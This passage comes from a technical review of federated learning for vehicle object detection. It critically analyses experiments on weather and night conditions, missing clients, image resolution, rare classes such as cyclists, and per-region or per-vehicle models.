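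The label-skew and feature-skew rows also need care. To create label skew, the researchers blacked out either the people or the vehicles in every image and then distributed the images unevenly, so clients differed in how much data they had as well as in class. To create feature skew, they added noise of increasing strength to the clients' images. The noisiest client gained most from federation, rising from 0.41 to 0.53, while the clean client stayed at 0.64. But noisy images are harder to learn from, and without a model trained on the same noisy images pooled together, it's unclear how much of the fall from 0.66 to 0.59 comes from differences between clients.

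The VisDrone clients averaged their weights after every batch, which left local models no time to drift, so these experiments provide little evidence about fleets that train for several passes between averages. All the results come from single runs, and the ± figures in the study show the spread among clients.

Spreading data thinly can also hurt detectors when clients have statistically similar data. Cherukuri and colleagues divided KITTI evenly among 60 clients, leaving each with at most about 125 images, and mAP fell to 69.7. Letting neighbouring clients share images gave each client five times as much data, and mAP rose to 88.1. Each client also took five times as many training steps per round, which may account for part of the gain. Real cars could not use this method, because federated learning is meant to avoid sharing images.

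### Day and night

Cherukuri and colleagues trained one group of clients on BDD100K's daytime images and another on its night images, then tested both groups' models under both conditions.

| Training clients | Test images | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv11 | Deformable DETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | Day | 57.2 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.85 |
| Day | Night | 48.8 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 42.35 |
| Night | Night | 50.5 | 54.2 | 53.1 | 49.77 |
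| Night | Day | 46.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 41.94 |

(The prose of the paper gives some of these figures differently, for example 52.9 for YOLOv8 trained and tested at night.)

YOLOv8 trained on daytime images lost 11.2 points at night. Training on night images recovered only 2.9 of them, and the remaining 8.3 reflect how much harder the night images are for this detector. A shortage of night data is unlikely to explain the gap, since BDD100K has about 31,300 night images and 33,900 daytime ones. Deformable DETR depended more on its training conditions, losing 21.5 points at night and recovering 7.4 with night training. Of the four detectors, it was the best on daytime images but the worst at night when only daytime clients had trained it, so daytime scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector.

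All clients within each of these federations had the same lighting, so the experiment measures the effect of having no night images at all. It does not show how night performance changes when a few night-driving cars join a mostly daytime fleet.

In experiments by Verhoog and colleagues, the clear-night client in Singapore had 71 training scenes and the rainy-night client had 13, compared with 265 for Boston on clear days. Training alone, the two night clients reached mAPs of only 0.14 and 0.01. FedAvg raised these to 0.28 and 0.20, even though it halved the Boston client's score. A model trained on the pooled data reached 0.60 and 0.58, so federated training achieved less than half of the improvement that the fleet's combined data could offer at night. The rainy-night result is only a rough indication because it rests on three validation scenes that lack six of the ten object classes.

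### Snow and rain

For weather, Cherukuri and colleagues compared YOLOv8 models trained on one kind of weather with a model trained on all of them:

| Test weather | Images | Trained on that weather | Trained on all weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 42,690 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Overcast | 10,009 | 65.5 | 62.1 |
| Snow | 6,316 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Rain | 5,808 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Cloudy | 5,619 | 63.9 | 63.7 |

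Snow shows the largest difference, 5.7 points. The all-weather data include snow, whereas the training images for FedDrive's rain test were all dry. Snow makes up only 9% of the images, so it has little weight in the average loss that training minimises. Pooled training might lose just as much on snow, but there is no pooled baseline for weather.

Another doubt is that Cherukuri and colleagues do not say whether the test images were also used for training. For each condition, they divided the images randomly among five clients and used client 3's share, 20% of the total, as the test set. If client 3 also trained on those images, the scores partly measure memorisation, and a model that sees only 6,000 snowy images thirty times each would have more chance to memorise them than one that sees 70,000 images of all kinds.

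Leakage alone doesn't explain the pattern, though, because specialised training gained nothing in rain and cloudy weather, which have about as many images as snow. Some of the snow difference may well be real, but its size and the absolute scores are uncertain.

*Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* compares its weather split with pooled training and with a version in which every participant has mixed weather. At 50% overlap, snow scored 59.7 with pooled training, 59.5 with mixed participants and 58.5 with participants split by weather. At 75% overlap, which demands more accurate boxes, the three scores were 35.6, 34.9 and 31.7. The averages over all weather hardly changed (35.7, 35.9 and 35.6), because cloudy images gained from the split while snow lost. A developer who looked only at the average, at either threshold, would have missed the loss in snow. Box accuracy matters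 for driving because the car uses the box to estimate where an object is.

The same study also tested the more realistic case in which only the server has labels, and those only for cloudy weather. A model trained on the cloudy labels scored 47.4 in snow. The clients then labelled their own images with a slowly updated copy of their local model and trained on those labels, which raised the snow score to 55.3 with ordinary averaging. The study's own method, FedSTO, reached 58.0. It first lets clients change only the part of the network that extracts image features, and later trains the whole network with a penalty that keeps the remaining layers from becoming redundant. Pooled training with every label scored 59.7, so for this kind of coverage gap, unlabelled images of snow gave most of the improvement that labelled ones would have.

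Simulated rain can be much milder than real bad weather. *RESFL* tested its detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, where FedAvg's score fell only from 38.5 to 37.1 as rain intensity rose from zero to 50%. That drop is about two standard deviations, and much smaller than the one in FedDrive, where rain halved the segmentation score.

### Late and missing clients

Asynchronous training lets the server merge each client's model as soon as it arrives, so fast cars do not have to wait for slow ones. In Cherukuri and colleagues' test, it scored lower than FedAvg by 16 to 17 points on BDD100K, 18 to 19 on nuScenes and 4 to 6 on KITTI.

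They explain that fast clients dominate the shared model. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, analyse this effect and call it heterogeneity amplification. They split the error in the server's update into sampling noise, delay (clients compute on an outdated model) and a bias that arises because only some clients contribute to each update. When clients' data differ, the bias pulls the model towards whoever reports most often. Their remedy keeps the latest gradient $U_i$ from each of the $n$ clients and averages all of them whenever a new one arrives:

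$$u = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i .$$

This removes the bias, but like FedStale it needs storage on the server for every client.

The explanation fits Cherukuri and colleagues' data poorly, because their clients hold such similar mixtures that domination by one should do little harm. The training budget is a more likely cause. They limited the asynchronous runs to ten updates. If each update merged one client's model, the BDD100K model received ten client contributions, while FedAvg received eighty. They also did not model network delays, which are the reason for using asynchronous training. The 42 to 46 points on BDD100K are therefore weak evidence of how asynchronous training would perform in a fleet given equal time.

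Unequal availability can bias ordinary FedAvg too. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*, illustrate this with two clients whose optima are 0 and 100, so that the best shared model is 50. Suppose the first is reachable in 80% of rounds and the second in 20%, independently. FedAvg then settles on average at

$$\frac{0.2 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 100 + 0.8 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 50}{0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 0.2} \approx 14 .$$

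The numerator is the sum of the rounds in which only the second client reports and those in which both do. Availability that rises and falls over time is also harmful. In a test with 100 clients classifying photographs of house numbers, accuracy dropped by more than 10% as the swings grew larger. A car that drives at night and parks out of network range by day would be the 20% client.

Cherukuri and colleagues removed clients one and two at a time from a federation trained on BDD100K. Removing any single client left mAP between 58.6 and 60.7, close to the full federation's 59.3 to 61.5. Removing clients 1 and 2, which together hold 75% of the objects, lowered it to 47.8. They conclude that the drop in performance depends on how much data is lost.

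Not all the figures follow that rule. Removing clients 3 and 4, which hold 19% of the objects, gave an mAP of 52.8, six points lower than removing client 1 alone, which holds half. Removing clients 5 and 6, which hold under 5%, gave 56.8, also lower than removing client 1. Random variation or some undescribed difference in how the clients dropped out must be affecting these scores. Since the eight clients hold similar mixtures, the experiment tests only the loss of volume. If the only car with snow images drops out, the fleet loses all its data on snow, but the average score may barely change.

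### Image resolution

Cars carry different cameras and computers, so they may have to train at different image sizes. Resolution had a much larger effect than the choice of aggregation method. On BDD100K, YOLOv8 with FedAvg scored 41.2 at 320 pixels, 61.5 at 640 and 66.7 at 960.

A car with limited memory would do better to reduce the batch size than to shrink the images. At 960 pixels with a batch of 4, YOLOv8 used about 8 GiB of GPU memory and scored 62.9. At 320 pixels with a batch of 32, it used slightly less memory and scored 21.7 points lower. Training takes longer, though, at 2,488 seconds for the largest client compared with 468 on a data-centre GPU, and a parked car's computer would take longer still. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui also got better results at higher resolution. On nuImages with ten classes, a larger version of YOLOv7 at 1,280 pixels scored 53.1, which is 5.5 points above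 the standard federated model and about level with the standard model trained on pooled data. However, the larger model sends twice as much data per exchange.

When only some clients used high resolution, the gain should have depended on how much data they held. On KITTI, setting the largest client to 960 pixels and the rest to 640 gave 88.5, and setting the largest to 320 gave 81.2. On BDD100K, however, moving only clients 7 and 8 to 960 pixels gave 64.0, at least 2.5 points above any YOLO model with every client at 640. Those two clients hold 1.5% of the objects, and FedAvg would give them about that much weight, so an effect this large is hard to believe unless the test images also changed size. This result suggests that differences of two or three points in this evaluation may be unrelated to the variable under study.

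### What simulated splits can and cannot show

Besides computing a pooled baseline, an experimenter who divides a public dataset among clients can divide the same images at random and see how much of the performance loss disappears. Such a test can show that a given procedure, on a given division, fails to use information the fleet has, but the result depends on the division the experimenter chose. These studies do not show whether a real fleet resembles Cherukuri and colleagues' eight near-identical clients or Verhoog and colleagues' five sharply different ones, so neither a gap of zero nor a gap of 35 points predicts the gap in a real fleet. Predicting it would require statistics from actual vehicles on who drives where, when and with what equipment.

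Splitting a dataset among clients only redistributes the conditions it already contains. BDD100K has 54 cloudy night images, and the weather categories in Cherukuri and colleagues' tests do not include fog, so no split can test a detector in fog. The clients also share one dataset's labelling rules and, in nuImages, one arrangement of six cameras. Carmakers that label cyclists differently or mount their cameras at other heights would introduce concept shift and feature skew that these simulations lack.

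These experiments are also limited in scale. Most have two to ten clients that report in every round, which is a reasonable model of a few national data centres. Only the semi-supervised tests approach the case of cars that report once, with unlabelled images.

*Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* made a full comparison for weather, but no one has yet done the same for darkness. That experiment would use the same day and night images in three arrangements: pooled, mixed across clients, and split so that only a few clients have night images. Each arrangement would need the same number of training passes and several random seeds, and the experiment would report pedestrian recall at night.

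## Experiments on rare and missing object classes

In most of the detection experiments above, every client held nearly the same mix of classes. A real fleet will also include cars that have never recorded a cyclist, because cyclists are scarce. *LTDA-Drive* (2025), a paper on generating extra images of rare classes, reports 14,357 cars, 2,207 pedestrians and 734 cyclists in the usual training half of KITTI. Divided among a hundred vehicles, the cyclists would come to about seven each, and a car that stays on motorways would have none.

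This kind of label skew matters for safety because the rare classes include people unprotected by a car body. The problem is hard to see in average scores. *FedSaaS* (2025) reports that two federated segmentation methods designed for domain shift, one of them FedDrive's, improved only certain classes over standard methods. Rarity alone also does not identify the class that fails. In *Error-Decomposed Class-Conditional Fusion for Statistically Guaranteed Hard-Category Robust Perception* (2026), errors were concentrated in one class even though another had fewer examples.

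### How a client without cyclists lowers the cyclist score

Many detectors examine a large number of candidate regions in each image and compute a score $z_c$ for every class $c$ in each region. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, $p_c = 1/(1+e^{-z_c})$. The label $y_c$ is 1 if the region contains an object of class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The classification loss for one region is

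$$L = -\sum_c \bigl[\,y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\bigr], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c .$$

Training moves each score against its gradient, which affects the cyclist score as follows:

1. In a region with a cyclist, the cyclist label is 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.6, the gradient is −0.4 and training raises the score.
2. In a region with a car, the cyclist label is 0. If the model gives cyclists a probability of 0.1 there, the gradient is +0.1 and training lowers the cyclist score slightly.
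3. In a region with only background, every label is 0, so training lowers the scores of all classes.

*Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* (2020) introduced the term "discouraging gradients" for these downward pushes. Each is small, but a rare class receives many of them and few upward ones. According to *Equalization Loss v2* (2020), the ratio of upward to downward gradients is about one for common classes and near zero for rare classes. *DropLoss for Long-Tail Instance Segmentation* (2021) reduces the discouraging gradients that come from background regions, but performance on frequent classes drops somewhat.

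A client without cyclists has only regions of types 2 and 3. None of its examples raises the cyclist score, so the local model keeps lowering it throughout local training. Pooled training includes the same cars and background, but it also includes cyclists, which raise the score. If the probability for a cyclist falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the upward gradient from that example grows from 0.4 to 0.7. In federated training, the client gets no such correction until the server next averages the models.

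Averaging then weakens what other clients have learned. Suppose only the last layer changes during a round, so that averaging weights is the same as averaging scores. The global model gives a distant cyclist a score of 1.0 (probability 0.73). One of five equally large clients has cyclists in its data and raises the score to 2.0 (0.88), while the other four lower it to 0 (0.50). The average is 0.4 (0.60). A planner that ignores detections with a probability below 0.7 would have reacted to this cyclist before the round but not after.

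The damage is worse when a client's images contain riders that nobody labelled, for instance because its annotation rules omit e-scooters. The rider's region then has the label 0, so a predicted probability of 0.6 produces a gradient of +0.6, and training lowers the score for the pattern the detector should find. *FedSeg* (Miao, Yang et al., 2023) describes a similar problem in segmentation, where clients disagree about which classes are foreground and which are background. The output affected depends on the detector. YOLOv5 has a separate output for whether a region contains any object, so background regions lower that output instead of the class scores.

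A client can partly correct for the imbalance in its own loss. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) found that local models often mistake minority classes for majority ones, and penalises high majority-class scores on minority examples. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) presents FedLC, which subtracts a handicap from each class's score during training. With $n_c$ examples of class $c$ on the client and a strength $\tau$, the loss for an object of class $y$ becomes

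$$-\log \frac{e^{\,z_y-\tau n_y^{-1/4}}}{\sum_c e^{\,z_c-\tau n_c^{-1/4}}} .$$

With 10,000 cars and 16 cyclists, the handicaps are $0.1\tau$ and $0.5\tau$, so a cyclist's score must exceed the car score by an extra $0.4\tau$ to reach the same loss. As a class's count approaches zero, its handicap grows without limit and the class drops out of the sum. A client without cyclists would therefore barely change the cyclist score. This protects what other clients have learned about cyclists, but it cannot supply cyclist examples.

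### KITTI with one class missing from each client

In *BlocksecRT-DETR*, from January 2026, Tahera, Rahman and colleagues tested missing classes directly. They divided KITTI among five clients and removed one class entirely from each client's training data. The labelled training objects were:

| Class | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,125 | 4,709 | 5,036 | 4,557 | 4,698 |
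| Van | 0 | 470 | 482 | 481 | 505 |
| Truck | 164 | 0 | 200 | 199 | 169 |
| Pedestrian | 592 | 704 | 0 | 648 | 676 |
| Cyclist | 311 | 265 | 161 | 0 | 218 |
| Tram | 120 | 82 | 88 | 86 | 0 |

RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector designed for real-time use, was trained for 15 rounds with ten local passes per round. The shared model reached an mAP of 94.06 at 50% overlap. A faster version, which discards half of the image tokens (the pieces of the image the transformer processes), scored 89.20.

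Tahera and colleagues take these results as evidence that clients learned their missing classes from one another, but they report no average precision or recall for any class. They do report a score for each client, between 95.4 and 96.2 with the standard detector, but it is unclear which images they used. They describe evaluation sets held by each client, but also state that every evaluation used a validation set on the server. One shared model tested on one set of images would give all five clients the same score. If client 3's score comes from its own images, the test may contain no pedestrians.

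With a mean average precision of 94.06 over eight classes, one class could still have scored as low as about 52. Pedestrians, for example, could have scored 60 if the other seven classes averaged about 99. For the faster version, the lowest possible score for one class is about 14.

The test was also mild. Four of the five clients had examples of each removed class, the reverse of the cyclist example above, and all five took part in every round. The detector started from weights pretrained on COCO and Objects365, two large collections of everyday photographs that include many people and bicycles. The experiment had no pooled baseline and no run with the classes spread evenly, so it does not show how much the missing classes reduced accuracy.

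The counts suggest that the split sorted whole images rather than just erasing labels. Client 3, which has no pedestrians, also has only 3 seated people, compared with 18 to 36 at the other clients, and the fewest cyclists of any client that has cyclists. Its images probably show streets with few people, so its data are more like those from a car on a motorway than data with missing labels. The splitting rule is still artificial. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui recommend dividing detection data by natural differences such as weather or location, where missing classes would coincide with different scenery.

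### When the vehicle that holds a class leaves

When Cherukuri and colleagues removed clients from a federation, the fleet lost training data but no object classes. Jang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MPT*, examined a harder case, in which one vehicle holds nearly all examples of a class and permanently leaves during training. They considered cars that train together at a charging site and leave when their owners need them.

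The main experiment uses labelled objects cropped from about 9,300 nuImages road scenes, in eight classes, so the network only has to classify objects that have already been located. One vehicle starts with 98% of the trucks and leaves at round 15 of 100, and the remaining vehicles share the other 2%. The measure is F1 for trucks, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is more informative about a rare class than overall mAP, but it does not determine recall. An F1 of 0.51 could mean a recall of 0.35 and a precision of 0.94, or a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.35.

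In a preliminary study with a small three-layer convolutional network, a vehicle left training and only 0.4% of the trucks remained in the data. Truck F1 fell below that of a run in which the vehicle stayed, and the gap persisted while overall accuracy kept rising. Jang and colleagues then made each of the eight classes the rare one in turn. F1 fell for every class, and it fell further when fewer examples remained.

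Their method, MPT, replaces the network's final classification layer with prototypes. A class's prototype is the average of the feature vectors that the network computes for its images, and a new image gets the class whose prototype is nearest. Before the departure, prototypes recognised trucks after fewer rounds than an ordinary classification layer. Afterwards, the remaining vehicles keep training the network, so the features of truck images move while the stored truck prototype stays where it was. MPT rebuilds the prototype after every round:

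1. When the vehicle leaves, the server writes the truck prototype as a weighted mix of the other classes' prototypes, with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, plus a remainder that the mix cannot reproduce.
2. After each later round, the remaining vehicles recompute their class averages with the new network, and the server applies the old weights to the new prototypes.
3. The server predicts the new remainder from the change in the spread of the other classes' features. It also measures the remainder on the few truck images that are left, which the vehicles keep out of training.
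4. It combines the two estimates, relying more on the measurement when more truck images remain.

The rebuilt prototype in round $t$ is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{truck}}(t) = \sum_k w_k\,\mu_k(t) + \alpha_t\, r_{\text{measured}}(t) + (1-\alpha_t)\, r_{\text{predicted}}(t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight of the measurement.

Suppose features have only two numbers, and that when the vehicle leaves, the prototypes are (5, 0) for buses, (1, 0) for cars and (4, 1) for trucks. The truck prototype is then three quarters bus and one quarter car, plus a remainder of (0, 1). Later, the bus prototype has moved to (9, 0), the car prototype has not moved, and the spread of features in the second direction has doubled. The same mix now gives (7, 0) and the predicted remainder doubles to (0, 2), so the rebuilt truck prototype is (7, 2). If truck images now lie around that point, they are 3.2 from the old prototype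 at (4, 1) but only 2.8 from the bus prototype, so a system that had kept the old truck prototype would classify the trucks as buses.

With the three-layer network and 1% of the trucks remaining, MPT reached an F1 of 0.516, compared with 0.435 for SDC, the strongest alternative, which estimates how far prototypes have moved from the features of individual images. With 10% remaining, MPT's lead over the best alternative shrank to three points. Results with 2% remaining depended heavily on the network:

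| Network | Prototype frozen at departure | SDC | MPT | Ideal prototype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-layer network | 0.210 | 0.436 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.394 | 0.444 | 0.470 | 0.430 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.317 | 0.321 | 0.364 | 0.342 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 0.178 | 0.285 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

The ideal prototype comes from running the test set's truck images through the current network. A slightly misplaced prototype can separate overlapping classes better, so the ideal prototype does not set a strict upper limit on performance.

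The frozen prototype scored 30 points lower than the ideal one in the three-layer network, but only 3.6 points lower in ResNet-18 and 2.5 in MobileNetV3. The severe forgetting in the preliminary study is therefore partly due to the network's very small size. On the transformer, MPT beat SDC by 0.2 points, well within the reported variation, but by 9 points when only 1% of the trucks remained. MPT also has a practical advantage because vehicles send only class-level statistics, whereas SDC needs features of individual images.

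Even the ideal prototype gave an F1 of at most 0.51 on these images. The remaining errors come from features that do not separate trucks well from other objects, and better tracking cannot fix them. Jang and colleagues suggest replacing the classification branch of a detector in the same way, but they have not tested this. MPT also needs the departing vehicle's latest statistics. At a charging site, starting the car could trigger a final upload, but a car that drives out of coverage would have no chance to send one.

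### Weighting clients by their labels

FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have, whatever the data contain. Khalil, Dege and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Handling for Robust Vehicular Object Detection*, tested a rule called FedLA that also looks at the classes. If client $i$ has $n_{ij}$ of the $n_j$ examples of class $j$, and there are $C$ classes, its weight is

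$$W_i = \frac1C \sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{n_{ij}}{n_j} .$$

In an example with three clients that hold 1,000 objects each, client A has 900 cars and 100 pedestrians, B has 950 and 50, and C has 400 and 600. If FedAvg weighted clients by object count, each would get a third of the weight. FedLA gives A 27%, B 24% and C 49%, because C holds 80% of the pedestrians.

The rule weights each client's whole model, so client C's larger weight also applies to what it learned about cars, and B's model, with 24% of the weight, still lowers the pedestrian score. The rule can also give too much weight to a few examples. If one vehicle holds the fleet's only five cyclists, it receives the entire share for that class, which in a two-class detector is half of the total weight.

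Khalil and colleagues trained a small YOLOv8 detector on nuScenes with only two classes, cars and pedestrians. Ten clients held equal numbers of images. Five of them took part in each of 50 rounds, making ten passes over their local data per round. In the skewed split, each client's data overrepresented one of the classes. They also tested FedProx+LA, which adds FedProx's penalty, and FedAvgL, which weights clients by their total number of labelled objects, regardless of class.

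| Method | mAP, even class mix | mAP, skewed mix | Rounds to reach an mAP of 50, skewed mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 59.7 | 54.0 | 34 |
| FedProx | 59.0 | 54.9 | 32 |
| FedAvgL | 59.7 | 50.8 | 43 |
| FedLA | 59.7 | 56.9 | 26 |
| FedProx+LA | 59.5 | 57.7 | 26 |

The skewed class mix lowered FedAvg's score by 5.7 points. FedLA recovered 2.9 of them and FedProx+LA 3.7. FedAvgL did worse than FedAvg, so the gains seem to come from using class counts rather than the number of objects. These differences are small compared with the gap to pooled training, which scored 77.9, about 18 points above every federated method even with a balanced class mix.

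Khalil and colleagues report only mAP and rounds, not recall or average precision for either class, so the result does not show whether the detector finds more pedestrians.

FedLA also requires each vehicle to report its class counts. Khalil and colleagues think the privacy risk may be small when the counts are anonymised. But FedLA's vehicles send the server the kind of information that the server had to infer in the attack by Yuca and colleagues.

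### Clients without labels

*Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, by Kim, Lin and colleagues, includes semi-supervised experiments in which only the server has labels and the clients label their own images. This self-labelling can harm the detection of rare classes. Detections that score above an upper threshold become labels, those below a lower threshold count as background, and those in between give only a soft target for whether an object is present. With a lower threshold of 0.1, a cyclist scored at 0.05 counts as background, and the client then trains its model to ignore that cyclist.

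Kim and colleagues report average precision by class, which most federated detection studies leave out. On Cityscapes, with images spread at random, the scores at 50% overlap on the unlabelled clients' data were:

| Training | Person | Car | Bus | Truck | Traffic sign | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server's labels only | 35.8 | 64.8 | 34.3 | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Self-labelling with FedAvg | 48.2 | 72.5 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 39.7 | 45.5 |
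| Self-labelling with FedBN | 37.5 | 61.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| FedSTO | 48.7 | 74.0 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Pooled, all labels | 56.0 | 78.8 | 57.1 | 28.3 | 51.0 | 54.2 |

FedSTO, Kim and colleagues' method, has a slightly higher mean than FedAvg, but its truck score is 6.6 points lower. FedBN almost stopped detecting buses and trucks while still scoring 61.8 on cars. Its local normalisation is designed to handle differences in conditions between clients, and the images here were spread at random, so the experiment is not a fair test of the method. The result still shows that a method designed for one kind of skew can perform very badly on rare classes.

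On BDD100K, with 100 clients that each held images of one kind of weather, self-labelling helped the rare classes most. Training on the server's labels alone gave scores of 16.0 for buses and 70.7 for cars on the clients' images. FedSTO raised the car score by two to three points, but it raised the bus score to 57.3 when a tenth of the clients took part in each round, 37.8 with a fifth and 43.8 with half. More participation should not halve the gain on buses and then restore part of it, so swings of up to 20 points in a rare class probably reflect noise. The car score varied by less than one point across the same runs.

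The researchers also tried focal loss, a standard remedy for class imbalance that gives hard examples more weight. It lowered the average mAP in the weather split from 55.8 to 42.8, which they call unexpected and don't explain. Many of the hard examples in self-labelled data may have wrong labels, which focal loss would then emphasise.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design FedSTO for extreme class imbalance between clients and that it could perform well on abundant classes but poorly on scarce ones. They evaluate five classes, which do not include cyclists, and do not report recall. Their evidence is more informative than an overall mAP, but it concerns buses and trucks more than the people most at risk.

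### Choosing vehicles and data by route

The methods so far treat each vehicle's data as fixed. *Sense4FL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that the classes a vehicle records depend on the streets it takes. The server predicts the routes of the available vehicles and estimates the class mix of each street block, either from sources such as satellite images and traffic information or from statistics that some vehicles upload. It then selects vehicles and decides how many blocks each should record before training.

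To compare a vehicle's data with the region's, they use a form of earth mover's distance. If $p_v^i$ is the share of class $i$ in the vehicle's data and $p^i$ its share in the region, the distance is

$$D_v = \sum_i \lvert p_v^i - p^i \rvert ,$$

which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 2 for mixes with no class in common. Their convergence bound depends on the average distance of the selected vehicles, multiplied by a factor $\delta$, plus the distance of their combined data. The factor is zero when vehicles take a single local step and grows with more steps, because local models then have time to drift. An invented region shows what this criterion favours:

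| Data | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Distance from region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole region | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| Motorway car | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.36 |
| City bus | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Motorway car and city bus combined | 79% | 16% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Suburban car | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |

With one local step, only the combined distance counts, and the motorway car and city bus are the better pair. With two local steps, $\delta$ is slightly above 1. The motorway car and bus then score about 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.40, while two suburban cars score 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A lower score is better, so the server would choose the suburban cars, which have never recorded a cyclist. The distance counts each class by its share, so leaving out a class that makes up 5% of the objects adds 0.10 to the distance. The server can compensate by giving some blocks more weight, as Ma and colleagues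 suggest for school zones. This would shift the target towards what vehicles see in those blocks.

Finding the exact best selection is computationally intractable for large fleets. Their algorithm first chooses vehicles with a small individual distance, then swaps vehicles in and out as long as the total improves. With two local steps, it guarantees a result within about twice the best possible value. The convergence bound assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

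Ma and colleagues ran simulations with nuImages in which about 100 vehicles were available in each round and the server chose ten to train YOLOv7, with two local steps each. They compared their selection method with choosing vehicles at random, choosing those most likely to upload in time, and choosing the set that covered the most street blocks. Their method gave a lower training loss and a higher mAP than all three, both when training from scratch on a district of Singapore and when adapting that model to Boston. They plot only loss and mAP, and do not report recall or average precision for any class. A few sample images show the other methods mistaking pedestrians for bicycles and trucks for barriers, but not how often this happens. The selection rule does not require a minimum number of images of a rare class, although a server that can estimate where cyclists ride has the information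 to add that requirement.

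## Experiments on regional and vehicle differences: one shared model or several

Most remedies so far aim to produce a single model for the whole fleet. When clients differ by country or vehicle, a developer can also train several models, or share most of a network and keep a few parts specific to each client. This choice affects how well a car performs both on its usual roads and elsewhere.

### One model, several, or a shared body

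Write $L_i(w)$ for the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on client $i$'s kind of data. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-domain Federated Object Detection*, contrast two objectives for $N$ clients:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{w_1,\dots,w_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(w_i).$$

Standard federated learning trains one global model for all clients. Personalised federated learning gives each client its own weights. Clustered federated learning lies in between, with one model for each group of clients, such as vehicles in the same region or of the same type.

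A developer can also split the network into a body $u$, averaged across all clients, and a part $v_i$ that client $i$ keeps, so that the client's loss becomes $L_i(u, v_i)$. FedBN does this by keeping batch normalisation local. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) proposes something similar for large pretrained models, with each vehicle fine-tuning selected modules for its own sensors.

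The personalised objective scores each model only on its own client's data, so it does not penalise poor performance on other clients' data. In the earlier two-client example, with losses $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $2(w-10)^2$, the best shared weight is 8, which gives the clients losses of 32 and 8. Separate weights of 0 and 10 reduce each client's loss on its own data to zero, but client 1's model then has a loss of 200 on client 2's data, and client 2's model has a loss of 50 on client 1's.

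### Why better averaging cannot settle concept shift

Suppose, for illustration, that two neighbouring countries use the same round sign with the number 50. One country means miles per hour, the other kilometres, and the labels record the limit in km/h. The same picture then has the correct label 80 in one country and 50 in the other. If the country that uses miles supplies 70% of the images, a shared model that gives the label 80 a probability $p$ has the average loss

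$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The best shared model therefore reads every such sign as 80. In the country that uses kilometres, a car that trusted it would drive at 80 through a 50 zone.

Pooled training has the same optimum as federated training, so correcting client drift only brings a federated model closer to the mistake a pooled model makes. Overall calibration would not reveal the problem, because the model's confidence is 0.7 and it is right 70% of the time across both countries, even though it is always right in one and always wrong in the other.

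The image and the country together determine the correct label, so the model needs both. Developers could add the country as an extra input or give each country its own output layer. For this sign, the simplest solution may be to train the network to read "50" everywhere and let other software apply the local unit.

Different annotation rules cause the same conflict. Suppose one company draws a cyclist's box around the rider alone, 60 by 120 pixels, and another includes the bicycle, 160 by 160 pixels. The smaller box lies inside the larger, so their overlap is 7,200/25,600, or 0.28. A detector that follows one rule perfectly would fail the usual 50% overlap test under the other. Separate output layers would let both companies keep their rules, but if the planner needs boxes to mean the same thing in every car, it would be better to agree on one rule and relabel the images.

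Yuca and colleagues ran traffic-sign experiments on German signs in 43 classes and Belgian signs in 62. They federated each country's data separately, so no model had to learn both countries' signs. The experiments therefore test label skew within a country, which a single global model can handle in principle.

Their starting point, FedLEx, trains one model shared by all clients. Before federated training, each client trains on its own data and records the squared change in each weight. The server averages these values and rescales them to between 0 and 1. During federated training, clients multiply each weight's update by its value, so weights that hardly changed in the initial training stay almost fixed. With 20 clients, two training in each round, and the most uneven class split, FedLEx beat FedAvg by an average of 18.66 percentage points on German traffic signs and 28.75 on Belgian ones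 over five runs.

The paper's own method, PPFLex, runs the same calculation on three servers. Each client splits its numbers into random-looking shares, so no server can read a client's contribution from its share alone. Accuracy stayed close to FedLEx's. Combining two clients' updates took between 20 seconds and 104 minutes, depending on how trustworthy the servers were assumed to be and on who generated the shares.

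### Grouping vehicles by region

Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FedRAV*, started from the observation that Cityscapes images taken near one another tend to contain similar mixtures of traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. Their system first groups vehicles into regions. Each vehicle sends its position $V_i$ and its class counts, which the server rescales into a vector $C_i$. The server then clusters the vehicles by the distance

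$$d(i,j) = \lVert V_i - V_j\rVert + \gamma\,\lVert C_i - C_j\rVert ,$$

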